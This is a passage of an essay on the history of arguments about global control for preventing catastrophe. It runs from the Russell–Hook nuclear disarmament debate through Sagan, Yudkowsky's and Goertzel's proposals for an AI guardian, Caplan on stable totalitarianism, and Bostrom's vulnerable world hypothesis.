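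The policy requires a long sequence of correct decisions, which is hard to achieve. A civilisation that must make 1,000 dangerous decisions, and has a 99.9% chance of getting each one right, has only a 37% chance of getting them all right. The policy is much safer if most errors are small enough to correct, but von Neumann had just argued that the earth was running out of room to absorb errors. His own judgement was not obviously cautious either, since Life magazine's 1957 obituary reported that he had favoured a preventive attack on the Soviet Union. He also overstated the case against bans. States can't separate peaceful from military nuclear work perfectly, but international inspectors have been doing it usefully for much longer than a decade.

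### Hook against Russell

By 1958 both superpowers had hydrogen bombs, and Russell was president of Britain's new Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament. He told an American journalist that he wanted both sides to disarm under controls. If the Soviet Union refused, he said, the West should disarm alone, even if that led to Communist domination. Sidney Hook, an American philosopher and former Marxist, attacked this view in The New Leader, an anti-Communist magazine, and the two exchanged articles there from April to July.

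They both assumed that a disarmed West would probably fall under Communist rule. Time magazine attributed this expectation to Russell as well, in a summary that Christianity Today (1958) repeated with disgust. Neither man thought Communist rule would be tolerable.

They disagreed about how likely war was if the West kept its weapons. Hook believed that a West visibly willing to fight would probably never have to, because Soviet leaders wanted to live and would attack only if they expected surrender. In Partisan Review, Hook (1962) called it "patently absurd" to limit the alternatives to nuclear war or surrender, since the balance of terror was already a third and might hold until both sides disarmed under inspection. He also warned that a West which gave up its weapons could end up both Red and dead. The fear was reasonable, since Communist states could fight each other, as Soviet and Chinese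 troops did on their border in 1969.

Russell thought that the balance could not hold forever. Even a 1% annual chance of nuclear war adds up to about 39% over fifty years and 63% over a hundred. Hook's policy was therefore sound only if the balance would end within decades or become safer with time. He gave reasons to hope for this but could not know it. Hook also denied that a nuclear war would certainly destroy everyone. If only one such war in twenty would cause extinction, a 39% chance of war is roughly a 2% chance of extinction, which makes Russell's position much weaker.

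Russell and Hook next disagreed about whether tyranny could be reversed. In *The Autobiography of Bertrand Russell*, Russell recalled telling Hook that nobody knows the future, and that while humanity survives, the future may be far better than the past. He cited Mongol rule, which he considered horrible under Genghis Khan and admirable under Kublai Khan a generation later. He admitted that Hook could have found plenty of examples on the other side. He ended by saying that any better world depends on hope, though he granted that this was "not a logical argument".

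Hook had the stronger argument on this point. He argued that people resisted Hitler with help from countries that were still free or at least hostile to him. A Communist world government would have no such enemies. It would set up false underground groups to catch real opponents. If it alone had nuclear weapons, it could threaten to destroy any community that sheltered a resistance movement. The people who had urged disarmament to avoid destruction would then have to urge surrender again for the same reason. Finnveden and colleagues later made a similar argument about AI.

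The Soviet Union's collapse in 1991 partly supports Russell, because it shows that a nuclear-armed Communist state could fall without a world war. But it is poor evidence that a worldwide tyranny would end. Soviet citizens could compare their lives with life in the West, and their government was bankrupting itself in a contest with rivals. Under the world domination that the two men were discussing, there would have been no West and no rivals.

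Hook also thought that people who would accept any terms to live would end by betraying everything else they valued. This is the worth argument, and anti-Communists liked to support it with the American revolutionary Patrick Henry's demand for liberty or death. *Russell's view of life without world government* reports Russell's answer that Henry's death might have helped to free other Americans, but a war that killed everyone would free nobody. Hook could fairly reply that he was proposing to run a risk and did not expect everyone to die.

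But the risk would fall on people who had no say in it. An adult may prefer death to servitude, and perhaps a nation may vote to fight despite terrible losses, but neither can make that choice for everyone who might live later. Surrender also commits later generations, who would be born under a regime they never chose and perhaps could not remove. Surrender and extinction are equal in this respect only if the tyranny is permanent. If it has some chance of ending, later generations could regain their freedom after a surrender, while extinction would leave no one to do so.

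Let a free future be worth 1 and extinction 0, and let *d* be the value of a future that begins with Communist domination, including whatever chance it has of becoming free again. If disarmament makes domination certain, keeping the weapons is the better choice when the total risk of extinction is below 1 − *d*. Someone with Russell's hopes might put *d* at 0.9 and accept a risk of at most 10%, or about 0.2% a year for fifty years. Someone with Hook's fears might put it at 0.2 and accept up to 80%, or about 3.2% a year. If both put the extinction risk at 1% a year, the first would disarm and the second would keep the weapons.

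Russell had once held something like Hook's view. In 1945 he wrote that he would prefer a war with atomic bombs to universal rule by a government as evil as the Nazis. His later change of mind is defensible, because a war with the few bombs of 1945 would have left most of humanity alive. Tyranny could therefore have been worse than war in 1945 but better than war after the hydrogen bomb.

### Jaspers, Kavka and the choice between disasters

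The German philosopher Karl Jaspers, who had lived through Nazi rule with his Jewish wife, argued in *The Future of Mankind* (1958, English translation 1961) that totalitarian rule was as grave a danger as the bomb's threat to life, because it could leave no life worth living. He refused to treat survival as the highest good and thought humanity might be justified in risking its existence for freedom. But he did not think anyone could calculate beforehand whether the risk was justified, or settle the question with a rule.

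Jaspers opposed a world state, which he expected to become a despotism. He preferred a confederation whose members would give up absolute sovereignty and the veto and accept inspection. He thought these institutions would fail unless people also changed how they thought and lived, and he put his main hope in that moral change. This is a demanding version of the case for growing up in freedom. Its weakness is that such a change might take generations, and throughout that time missiles could reach their targets about half an hour after launch. For the meantime, Jaspers offered little beyond accepting the same risk that Hook accepted.

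Gregory Kavka, an American philosopher, applied decision theory to the problem in a 1980 paper and then in *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence* (1987). He assumed that nobody knows exactly how likely or how bad each disaster is, but that people can still judge which is more likely. A familiar rule for such cases, maximin, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. If nuclear war is worse than domination, and disarmament makes war impossible, then disarmament is the maximin choice, however unlikely war may be. Kavka rejected this reasoning and proposed a disaster avoidance principle, which is to choose the option with the lowest probability of any disaster. He believed that domination after disarmament was more likely than war under deterrence, so keeping the weapons was the better choice under his principle.

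Suppose that deterrence carries a 20% chance of nuclear war and disarmament a 60% chance of domination. Kavka's principle favours deterrence. If domination is a loss of 1 and nuclear war a loss of *L*, the expected losses are 0.2*L* and 0.6, so the principle agrees with expected value as long as nuclear war is less than three times as bad as domination. Kavka applied his principle only where the disasters are of broadly similar size. A war that kills tens of millions of people plausibly meets that condition, but the condition is hard to defend for extinction if future generations count, because *L* could then be in the thousands. Much of the dispute between Hook and Russell therefore depends on whether humanity would survive the war.

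McMahan (1986) objects that the "red or dead" debate greatly oversimplifies, since no actual policy offers a simple choice between Soviet domination and nuclear war. He is right about the policies, because a government that keeps its weapons can still negotiate, improve its warning systems or cut its arsenal, and each step changes the probabilities that Kavka's rule takes as given.

### What survival shows

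No world state has formed since 1945, and there has been no nuclear war. Hook's prediction that the balance of terror could continue has therefore been more accurate than the forecast of one world or none. This doesn't settle whether the gamble was wise, because a reckless gamble can succeed by luck.

Even taken at face value, eighty years without nuclear war is weaker evidence of a low yearly risk than it may seem. The chance of avoiding nuclear war for that long would have been about 92% at a yearly risk of 0.1%, and 45% at a yearly risk of 1%. Someone who initially thought these two levels of risk equally likely should now favour the lower one by only about two to one. A yearly risk of 5% looks implausible, since the chance of avoiding nuclear war for eighty years would then have been less than 2%.

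Even this modest inference is doubtful for wars that would have killed everyone. Nobody would be alive to look back on such a war, so every generation that examines its own history finds that it survived, whether the risk was tiny or enormous. Von Neumann overlooked this when he took comfort from the human species having come through earlier tests. Some philosophers reply that safer worlds contain more people over time, so being alive is some evidence of living in one, but the dispute remains unsettled. The absence of smaller nuclear wars is easier to interpret, because many people would have survived to record them.

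Near misses are better evidence of the risk. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, the captain of a Soviet submarine harassed by American forces apparently considered firing a nuclear torpedo, and by some accounts another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it. In November 1979 a training tape put a simulated Soviet attack on the live screens of American air defence. In September 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet duty officer, received a satellite warning of five American missiles and correctly reported it as a false alarm. Although optimists can say that the safeguards worked each time, in two of the three cases the safeguard was apparently one man's judgement, and nobody had designed the system to depend on it.

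These episodes also bear on the learning argument, because governments learned something from the Cuban crisis. In 1963 Washington and Moscow set up a direct line and banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere. But the learning was incomplete, since there were false alarms in 1979 and 1983.

States also built controls much weaker than Baruch's. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, nearly every country without nuclear weapons has promised not to acquire them and lets international inspectors check its nuclear material. The five recognised nuclear powers promised to pursue disarmament but have kept large arsenals. No international authority owns the plants, and the Security Council veto remains. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but today nine do. The treaty is one reason, though American alliances and the expense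 of a bomb programme also discouraged governments. A determined state can still build a bomb, as North Korea showed when it announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a weapon three years later.

This record is evidence against the claim that only a world government could contain nuclear danger, and against von Neumann's view that partial bans soon break down. It doesn't show that partial controls would work for every technology. Enriching uranium happens to take large, expensive plants that inspectors and satellites can find. In his later "easy nukes" thought experiment, Bostrom imagines a world where people can make nuclear weapons without such plants.

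## Technological adolescence and proposals for a guardian (1970s–2012)

The nuclear record covers only one civilisation, which has survived so far. The American astronomer Carl Sagan spent decades arguing for a search for radio signals from other stars, partly because a civilisation able to send one might already have survived the same danger humanity faced.

### What a survivor would prove

Sagan had the idea of technological adolescence before he is known to have used the phrase. In *The Cosmic Connection* (1973), he called self-destruction "a possibly common fate of societies shortly after they reach the technical phase". The earliest confirmed use of the phrase is in his article *The Quest for Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, which Smithsonian Magazine published in 1978, according to Reality Sandwich's *Techno-Adolescence and Type I Civilizations*. The magazine Cosmic Search later reprinted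 it. Sagan wrote that a single message from space would show that "it is possible to live through technological adolescence", because the sender had done it. The Soviet astrophysicist Iosif Shklovskii used a similar image in a remark quoted by Centauri Dreams, saying that humans are "only infants" in science and technology.

A message from another civilisation would not show that most civilisations survive. In 1973 Sagan estimated that the number of technical civilisations in the Galaxy is about a tenth of their average lifetime in years, which implies that a new one appears every ten years. Suppose that 99 out of 100 destroy themselves within a century and the other one lasts ten million years. At any moment there would be about ten young civilisations and 10,000 old ones. Almost any signal would therefore come from a survivor, even though each new civilisation had only a 1% chance of surviving.

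The number of stars astronomers searched before finding a signal would be better evidence of the odds of survival. Sagan reported that they had examined fewer than 1,000. If there were 10,000 civilisations among 250 billion stars, astronomers should expect to check about 25 million stars before finding one, so success after 1,000 would suggest that survivors are far more common.

Nobody has found such a message. Some scientists infer from the silence that technical civilisations destroy themselves, but Sagan thought it too early to despair. He listed other explanations, including a waiting period before contact, "so as to give us a fair opportunity to destroy ourselves first". Beings who waited for that reason would have decided not to be humanity's guardians.

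A bare signal also wouldn't reveal how its senders survived. They might have learned restraint or lived under a guardian for a million years. Sagan's survivors in *Pale Blue Dot* place limits on what anyone may do, but he doesn't say who enforces them. He expected any civilisation that had lasted long enough to contact us to be neutral or benign. That doesn't follow from its age, since a tyranny that had removed every cause of its own collapse would also be very old.

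Sagan hoped that a message from an extraterrestrial civilisation might include advice on avoiding technological disaster. George Wald, a biologist and Nobel laureate, found the prospect terrifying. At a 1972 symposium, whose transcript was published as *Life Beyond Earth and the Mind of Man* (Berendzen, ed., 1973), Wald said he would be proud if people worked out how to cure cancer or control nuclear fusion, but that passively receiving the answers would be altogether different. He feared that humanity would be attached to a superior civilisation "as by an umbilical cord" and that its own arts and sciences would lose their point.

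This is a version of the worth argument in which nobody loses any freedom. The physicist Philip Morrison replied that the exchange would be slow and difficult, more like Europe's inheritance of about 10,000 books from the Greeks. People would spend generations interpreting the material and testing whether it was right. He thought the most valuable part would be an account of how the senders had built a world that lasted. Sagan added that humanity could ignore anything it disliked. I think most readers would agree that Morrison and Sagan have the stronger argument, because senders several hundred light-years away can't force humanity to do anything, whereas a guardian on Earth could.

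### An adolescent with no parent

Toby Ord revived the metaphor in *The Precipice* (2020). A typical mammal species lasts about a million years and humanity is about 200,000 years old, so on the scale of an 80-year life it would be about 16, old enough to get into serious trouble. Adults set limits for 16-year-olds, but Ord admits that humanity has no caring guardian and must set its own. He hopes that it will first make itself safe and then take time to consider its values, in what he calls the long reflection.

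His admission removes much of what makes parental authority acceptable. Parents have been adolescents and have seen other people grow up. They usually love the child, they answer to courts and neighbours, and their authority ends at a fixed age even if the child is still foolish. No human being has ever lived in a technologically adult civilisation, so a human guardian of humanity, unlike a parent, would be as inexperienced as those under its authority.

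The metaphor still supports some limits. A civilisation can restrain itself with a treaty, much as a teenager whose parents are away can hand the car keys to a friend before a party. But the metaphor is falsely reassuring about the outcome. Most teenagers grow up because their brains and bodies mature roughly on schedule, and everyone has seen this happen. No known process makes a civilisation wiser with age, and biologists have rejected the old analogy between an individual's growth and a species' evolution. The metaphor remains popular, and Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has applied it to AI.

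### Giving up knowledge or gaining it faster

A civilisation without a guardian has to decide for itself which technologies to leave alone. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued in his Wired article *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000) that people should give up the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He worried that the products of genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics might copy themselves, and that a small group could misuse them without the rare materials and large plants that a nuclear bomb requires.

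Joy's precedent was the American decision to abandon biological weapons, followed by the convention of 1972. He accepted that his own proposal would need much more extensive verification, mostly in commercial laboratories, and he wanted scientists to adopt a strict ethical code and report violations. The precedent is mixed, because the Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, and the treaty provided no inspectors who might have discovered this. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, the AI researcher Goertzel (2011) raised a related objection. He expected China and Russia to see an opportunity and carry on if the United States stopped work on AI, synthetic biology and nanotechnology.

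The Oxford physicist David Deutsch recommended nearly the opposite in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He holds that all evils come from insufficient knowledge. He points out that before people could make fire, some must have died of cold while sitting on the materials that would have saved them. Nobody can predict what will be discovered, so nobody can know which research will turn out to be dangerous or which will supply the defence. A society that slows down to be safe remains exposed to dangers it doesn't yet understand. Deutsch expects open societies to stay ahead of their enemies because they correct their errors faster.

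Deutsch also answers Bostrom's objection that nobody learns from extinction. He follows the philosopher Karl Popper, who said that people can let their theories die in their place. Engineers can reject a bad bridge on paper, and critics can find the flaw in a dangerous experiment before anyone performs it. This works when the flaw is visible beforehand and the people running the experiment listen to their critics.

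Joy and Deutsch disagree most sharply about defence. Joy thought a protective shield against rogue nanomachines might itself attack living things, so research on defences could add to the danger. How much faster research helps depends on where the risk comes from. Suppose a new weapon creates a 1% yearly risk of catastrophe until a defence exists. If faster research cuts the wait from 20 years to 5, the total risk falls from about 18% to 5%. But if an experiment carries a 10% risk the moment someone performs it, faster research only brings that moment forward and leaves less time for criticism. Deutsch's argument is therefore strong against a general slowdown, but much weaker against banning one experiment or delaying publication of a recipe for a plague until a vaccine exists.

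### Setting the rules without running people's lives

Joy's inspectors would have been human, but other writers of the period considered guardians that might not be. Bostrom described a singleton, a world order with one highest decision-maker, without specifying whether that decision-maker would be human. He thought a singleton was more likely than not, because people have moved from bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nations and international organisations. This trend is weak evidence, since empires have also broken up and the world has far more sovereign states now than in 1945.

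In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom gave a further reason for a singleton. Free competition might slowly favour beings that work and copy themselves efficiently but no longer enjoy anything, and perhaps aren't even conscious. Nobody would choose this result, but any competitor who resisted it alone would lose out. He argued that only a singleton could prevent it. Those who think humanity should grow up in freedom need an answer to this, because practice at avoiding disasters is little help when each step looks harmless and everyone has a reason to take it.

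Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, worked on what such an authority should aim for. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he proposed that a superintelligent AI should work out what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. This would guide the AI instead of humanity's present orders or its programmers' morality. He gave the example of a man who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so a helper who understood him would give him box B.

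The AI would act only where these improved wishes agreed, and it would need more agreement to steer humanity towards a narrow outcome than to prevent one. Yudkowsky also suggested a final check by a person who could see the predicted result and veto it but not edit it. He wanted to leave humanity in charge of its own destiny and to give people no reason to fight over control of the AI.

The proposal is the period's most serious attempt to answer the entitlement argument, but it relies on hypothetical consent. The man with the boxes can open box B and see that his helper was right. People who dislike what their wiser selves supposedly want can't check this way, and the AI would be imposing on them the conclusions of people who don't exist. A committed believer might reject the extrapolated result because the extrapolation had removed the belief. Goertzel also raised a practical objection,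 calling Yudkowsky's proposals "extremely speculative" and expecting them to require astounding breakthroughs in mathematics.

Five years later, in *Free to Optimize* (2009), Yudkowsky considered how much a benevolent superintelligence should do for people. He began with the legal principle that courts should follow precedent. A judge who ignored it might reach a better result in each case, but people could no longer predict the consequences of their actions. An AI that kept stepping in to improve individual lives would cause the same problem on a far larger scale. Everything would turn out well because of the AI's decisions, not because of anything people had done. He preferred an AI that improved the general rules of the world, which would work much like laws of nature, and left people to make their own way within them.

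Such a guardian could make a world-destroying act impossible and still let people fail in business, marry badly or lose an election. They would have plenty to learn from, so the learning and worth arguments are much weaker against it than against a guardian that manages everyone. The entitlement argument is as strong as before, because someone would have chosen these rules, unlike the law of gravity, and people might be unable to change them.

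### The AI Nanny

In 2011, Goertzel, who led a company trying to build human-level AI, published a proposal he considered more practical: an AI Nanny that would protect humanity for a while and then step aside. A longer academic version followed in 2012. Goertzel, a self-described rebel who hated bosses, disliked the idea himself, but he compared it to government, which he found both offensive and necessary.

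He assumed that nobody can halt technological progress, that small groups will be able to do ever more damage, and that humans will be less and less able to monitor them. He also assumed that a nanny is significantly easier to build than a superintelligence that would reliably produce a good future. His one moral premise was that permanent limits on technology are undesirable.

The Nanny would be about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes, which Goertzel called only mildly superhuman. It would have access to worldwide surveillance and would control a huge force of robots, robot factories, self-driving cars and building automation systems. Its fixed goals would include ending disease, involuntary death and scarcity, and preventing any technology that threatened its ability to do its job. It would be strongly inhibited from changing its goals, from quickly becoming more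 intelligent, and from doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it. It would also have to consider suggestions from thoughtful people that it had misunderstood its instructions.

Within 200 years, the Nanny would have to hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI, not to humanity, so people would still have a guardian. They would use the time before the handover to learn how to build a good successor, and Goertzel hoped that they would then have many more choices, including staying as they were. If 200 years proved too short, he said, one obvious possibility was to launch the Nanny again for another couple of centuries. This is close to the process MacAskill later warned about, in which temporary control is repeatedly renewed.

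In answering objections he had heard, Goertzel agreed that the project would need something like a world government, or else one party that installed the Nanny without asking anyone. He expected the Nanny to keep its goals despite its power, because he took the saying that power corrupts to be about human psychology. Another objection was that the builders might secretly program it to obey only them. He replied, among other things, that they had a reason not to try, because rivals who suspected it would probably capture and torture them for the password. He also thought an open, international project would reduce the danger. He answered only "Oops" to the worry that someone might discover a fatal flaw just after the launch, when nobody could undo it.

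Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who worked at the institute Yudkowsky had co-founded, objected in *Intelligence Explosion* (2012) that a safe nanny may be about as hard to build as a safe superintelligence. Goertzel had already rejected the stronger claim that the nanny would be harder to build, calling it wholly implausible. Keeping an AI's goals fixed while it repeatedly redesigns itself is very difficult, and the nanny would avoid that problem by not redesigning itself.

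He was right about that problem, but the two projects share several others. The builders of either would have to specify what people value, make sure the AI interpreted it correctly, and keep some way to correct mistakes in a system that could overpower them. Goertzel admitted that specifying the goals was a tough problem without a perfect solution.

The dispute matters because the Nanny is an extra step that could fail. Suppose that a direct attempt at a safe superintelligence has a 30% chance of success, and that 200 years of protected research would raise this to 70%. If the Nanny has a 50% chance of working safely, the two steps together succeed 35% of the time, slightly better than the direct attempt. If building a safe Nanny is as hard as building a safe superintelligence directly, they succeed only 21% of the time. Goertzel's case therefore depends on the Nanny being considerably easier.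 The example assumes that a failed Nanny would be fatal, which seems fair for a machine that controls the world's robots.

Goertzel did not become a general supporter of central control. In a 2015 review of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, he wrote that Bostrom and Yudkowsky had exaggerated the danger, often treating the possibility of a terrible outcome as if they had shown it to be likely. He also criticised as elitist the idea that a small group should develop advanced AI in secret.

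A 2025 proposal for a gentler guardian reverses the common picture of AI as humanity's child and suggests modelling a superintelligence on a good parent. The AI would let people make small mistakes in protected conditions, respect values that differed from its own, and gradually withdraw its support as they became more competent. This allows for the learning argument and resembles the way Perske's Swedish trainers worked. But people would have to build a good parent while they were still immature. The AI would also decide when they were ready for independence, as the British did in India. People might never catch up with a superintelligence the way children catch up with their parents, so the time for it to withdraw fully might never come.

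### Why past tyrannies ended

In *The totalitarian threat*, the American economist Bryan Caplan (2008) examined the risks of any world authority, asking whether a totalitarian government could take over the world and last. Totalitarian governments killed over 100 million civilians in the twentieth century. Caplan attributed only a small part of their brutality to the need to stay in power, and most of it to the effort to turn ordinary, self-interested people into willing servants. A regime with better ways of changing people might need much less violence, and its subjects would have less reason to rebel.

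The main totalitarian regimes did not last long. Nazi Germany lost a war. In a 2005 Econlib summary of his chapter, Caplan noted that the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and that Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to relatively normal lives after Mao. A leader's death endangers such a regime because his successors may not share his zeal, and they have good reason to want to end purges that could kill them too. Comparison with freer and richer countries also weakened the rulers' faith in their own system.

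Technology could remove these causes. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* summarises Caplan's argument that better surveillance would expose dissidents before they could organise, drugs or genetic selection might make people more docile, and longer lives for leaders would postpone the problem of succession. A single world state would also remove the outside checks that Hook and Bostrom described. North Korea suggests that even existing checks can fail. Its ruling family has passed power from father to son twice and kept its people from learning much about life in the South.

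Goertzel's Nanny would have most of the features on this list. It would watch everyone, never grow old, and have no neighbouring states. The same features that would make it an effective protector if it worked as he intended would make it very hard to remove if it didn't.

An evolutionary objection is that no such regime could be permanent, because natural selection would eventually favour people who could resist it. But that might take tens of thousands of generations, and only about 40 generations pass in a thousand years. A regime that controlled who had children could also select for obedience.

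In his chapter, and again on Econlib (2008), Caplan estimated a 5% probability that a totalitarian world government would emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand more. He did not derive this figure from a model or data set, and he said that it involved guesswork. The chapter also puts the probability at 0.1% if the number of countries doesn't fall and 25% if it falls to one. These figures imply that he gave a single world state at most a 20% chance of forming, since a higher chance would bring the total above 5%.

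Caplan's 25% estimate counts against a world authority because it is above the 17.5% limit in the starting case of the break-even example. At 25%, the expected value of control is about 0.74, compared with 0.80 for freedom. But Caplan was estimating the chance of a tyranny that lasts a thousand years or more, which needn't be permanent. If it lasted exactly a thousand years of a 10,000-year future, with freedom afterwards, control would be worth about 0.93. His estimate also covers every kind of world state, including those created by conquest, so it may be too high for an authority that free countries designed with narrow powers.

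Caplan warned that turning to world government to prevent other catastrophes could make totalitarianism, which he considered the greater threat, more likely. He thought history shows that moderation and inaction are underrated. Whether totalitarianism is the greater threat depends on the size of the other risks. A yearly extinction risk of one in 20,000 adds up to about 5% over a thousand years, the same as his figure for tyranny. If the yearly risk is well above that, as many writers on new technology believe, extinction is more likely than tyranny, but a world state would still have to reduce the risk of extinction by more than it increased the risk of tyranny.

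## The vulnerable world hypothesis and its critics (2019–2024)

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom considers the possibility that some future invention could make devastation almost certain unless policing and global governance became far stronger than they are now. This danger might justify moving towards world government despite Caplan's warning on Econlib. A civilisation that refused control would then be accepting near-certain ruin, which is much harder to defend than accepting some risk in order to mature.

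### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People have drawn many balls, mostly white, and no black one so far. Bostrom attributes this to luck, because people have not been especially careful and cannot put a ball back.

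Bostrom's main example is "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if it had needed only a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. In that scenario, Szilard could not have persuaded other physicists to keep quiet without telling them why. If the government had closed every physics department, the physicists would have wondered what it was hiding, and some would have worked it out.

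Confiscating glass and batteries might have become politically possible after a few cities had burned, but some people would already have hidden supplies by then. In Bostrom's optimistic version, people abandon the cities and live without electricity, while the police raid homes and perhaps execute anyone caught with forbidden materials. In the pessimistic version, factions fight nuclear civil wars until nobody can build a bomb. Survivors would remember the method, so the danger would return as soon as they could make glass and electricity again.

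The hypothesis itself is more general. If technological development continues, humanity will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation "extremely likely", unless it sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. That condition has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that more than 99% of people strongly oppose.
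- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially when states think their security is at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many are self-interested, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

Devastation means the death of at least 15% of the world's population (about 1.2 billion people today), or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. Bostrom set the threshold below extinction because he thinks even people who distrust surveillance would accept much more of it to prevent the occasional destruction of whole regions.

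The lower threshold makes the hypothesis easier to believe, but it also weakens the case for risking permanent tyranny. If devastation has a 90% probability without control, and one devastation in ten permanently ruins humanity's prospects, the existential risk is 9%. On the scale of the earlier break-even example, where a permanent tyranny is worth 0.1, an authority that prevented every devastation would be worth having only if its chance of becoming a permanent tyranny was below 10%. If every devastation permanently ruined humanity's prospects, the same authority would be no worse than freedom even if it were certain to become a permanent tyranny. This comparison leaves out the 1.2 billion deaths, which matter a great deal to anyone who doesn't judge policies only by the long-run future.

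Those figures also apply only if the hypothesis is true. Someone who gives it a 20% chance, and sees no danger if it is false, should cut the limit from 10% to 2%. Bostrom writes more generally that the strength of his reason for control is roughly proportional to the probability of the hypothesis.

### Four ways to be vulnerable

Bostrom distinguishes four types of vulnerability, which need different remedies.

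| Type | Example | How the damage happens | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Easy nukes | A few people want mass destruction and can easily cause it | Near-perfect policing in every country |
| 2a | Safe first strike | Powerful states have strong incentives to attack | A way to bind states |
| 2b | Worse global warming | Huge numbers of people each do slight harm for a small gain | Enforceable rules in enough countries |
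| 0 | Surprising strangelets | Responsible people make an honest mistake | More caution by everyone who can use the technology |

A Type-1 technology can be extremely easy to use and moderately destructive, or moderately easy to use and extremely destructive. Most cities would probably survive if five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, but civilisation would probably last only a few years if the same five could make a germ that killed billions.

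By the mid-1960s both superpowers had weapons that could survive a surprise attack, and missile submarines were particularly hard to find. In his example of a safe first strike, Bostrom imagines that submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect. Each side would then have had good reason to strike first, if only because it expected the other to do so.

In the worse version of global warming, the climate is several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases, and temperatures rise by 15 or 20 degrees instead of about three. No single driver or factory could cause the disaster, but nearly all of them would have a reason to do things that contribute to it.

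Strangelets are hypothetical particles that might convert ordinary matter into a different form. Physicists consider it extremely unlikely that an accelerator experiment could destroy the planet this way, but Bostrom worries about a hidden flaw in calculations of this kind. Before the first atomic test in 1945, scientists correctly calculated that the explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. In 1954, however, American scientists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test to yield six megatons, or at most eight. It yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb would not contribute.

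Type-1 vulnerabilities are the hardest problem for anyone who hopes that humanity will become wise enough to look after itself, because one person could still destroy a society whose average judgement had improved enormously. Greater wisdom would help much more with the danger of a safe first strike, because only a few states would need to change. Bostrom remarks that the situation would be far less alarming if the rival states felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do.

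### The case for policing and global governance

Bostrom considers four ways to stabilise a vulnerable world. Humanity could restrict technological development, change the range of people's motives, create extremely effective preventive policing, or create effective global governance.

Bostrom rejects a general halt to technology as unrealistic, and he counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe. But he supports avoiding particular lines of research. For example, laser enrichment of uranium might slightly reduce the price of nuclear power, but it could also make bomb material much easier to produce.

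Changing people's motives would do little to reduce the risk from Type-1 technologies. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people who want mass destruction would reduce the risk by only 5% or 10%. He reasons that nobody knows whether a given technology would require one such person or thousands, and that each order of magnitude is about equally likely. Halving the number of such people lowers it by about 0.3 of an order of magnitude, which would make a difference in about 10% of cases if the uncertainty covers three orders of magnitude, and in about 5% if it covers six.

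This leaves policing and governance. To show what intensive policing might involve, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck with cameras and microphones pointing in every direction. Software interprets the recordings as they arrive and sends anything suspicious to a "freedom officer", who can question the wearer or dispatch a drone or a police unit. The system blurs intimate body parts, and both software and people watch the officers for abuse. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names as a reminder of how a government might use such a system.

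Bostrom calculates that monitoring everyone in the world would cost less than 1% of world GDP if the price fell to about $140 per person per year. His figure is about right. In 2019 the total would have been about $1.1 trillion, or roughly 0.8% of world output adjusted for price differences between countries and 1.2% at market exchange rates. He thinks the savings on crime might pay for the system. Cost is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle.

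Policing inside each country would not be enough if one country refused to take part. Bostrom writes that with a germ that could kill billions, it would be "unacceptable if even a single state fails" to control its citizens adequately, even if its constitution guaranteed privacy. Global governance would force such a state to comply. He adds that, for the hypothesis, one superpower strong enough to impose a solution in an emergency would theoretically be enough. The entitlement argument rejects exactly this kind of imposition, and Bostrom doesn't claim that such a power would be legitimate.

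Bostrom also argues against waiting for the danger to appear, because a reliable monitoring system would take many years to build, while a newly published method of mass killing might leave only hours or days to react. A government could build the system in advance and leave it mostly unused, but he accepts that this would create "turnkey totalitarianism", since a later government could switch the system on. He suggests requiring several independent bodies to consent before anyone sees the data. He also thinks a careful project in calm times might prevent a more dangerous one in a crisis.

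Bostrom concedes other dangers too. Like Caplan, he thinks better surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and he adds that it could let an intolerant majority hunt down people with unpopular beliefs. A world government would also be a single point of failure, without the outside correctives he had listed in 2005.

Bostrom argues that the vulnerable world hypothesis is one reason in favour of surveillance and world government, but that other reasons might outweigh it. He makes no overall recommendation about either, though critics have sometimes treated the Panopticon as his plan for the world. He explicitly leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. In practice, he suggests starting with narrower measures, such as requiring background checks in some laboratories and having a small number of closely monitored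 companies make DNA to order.

### Is control necessary?

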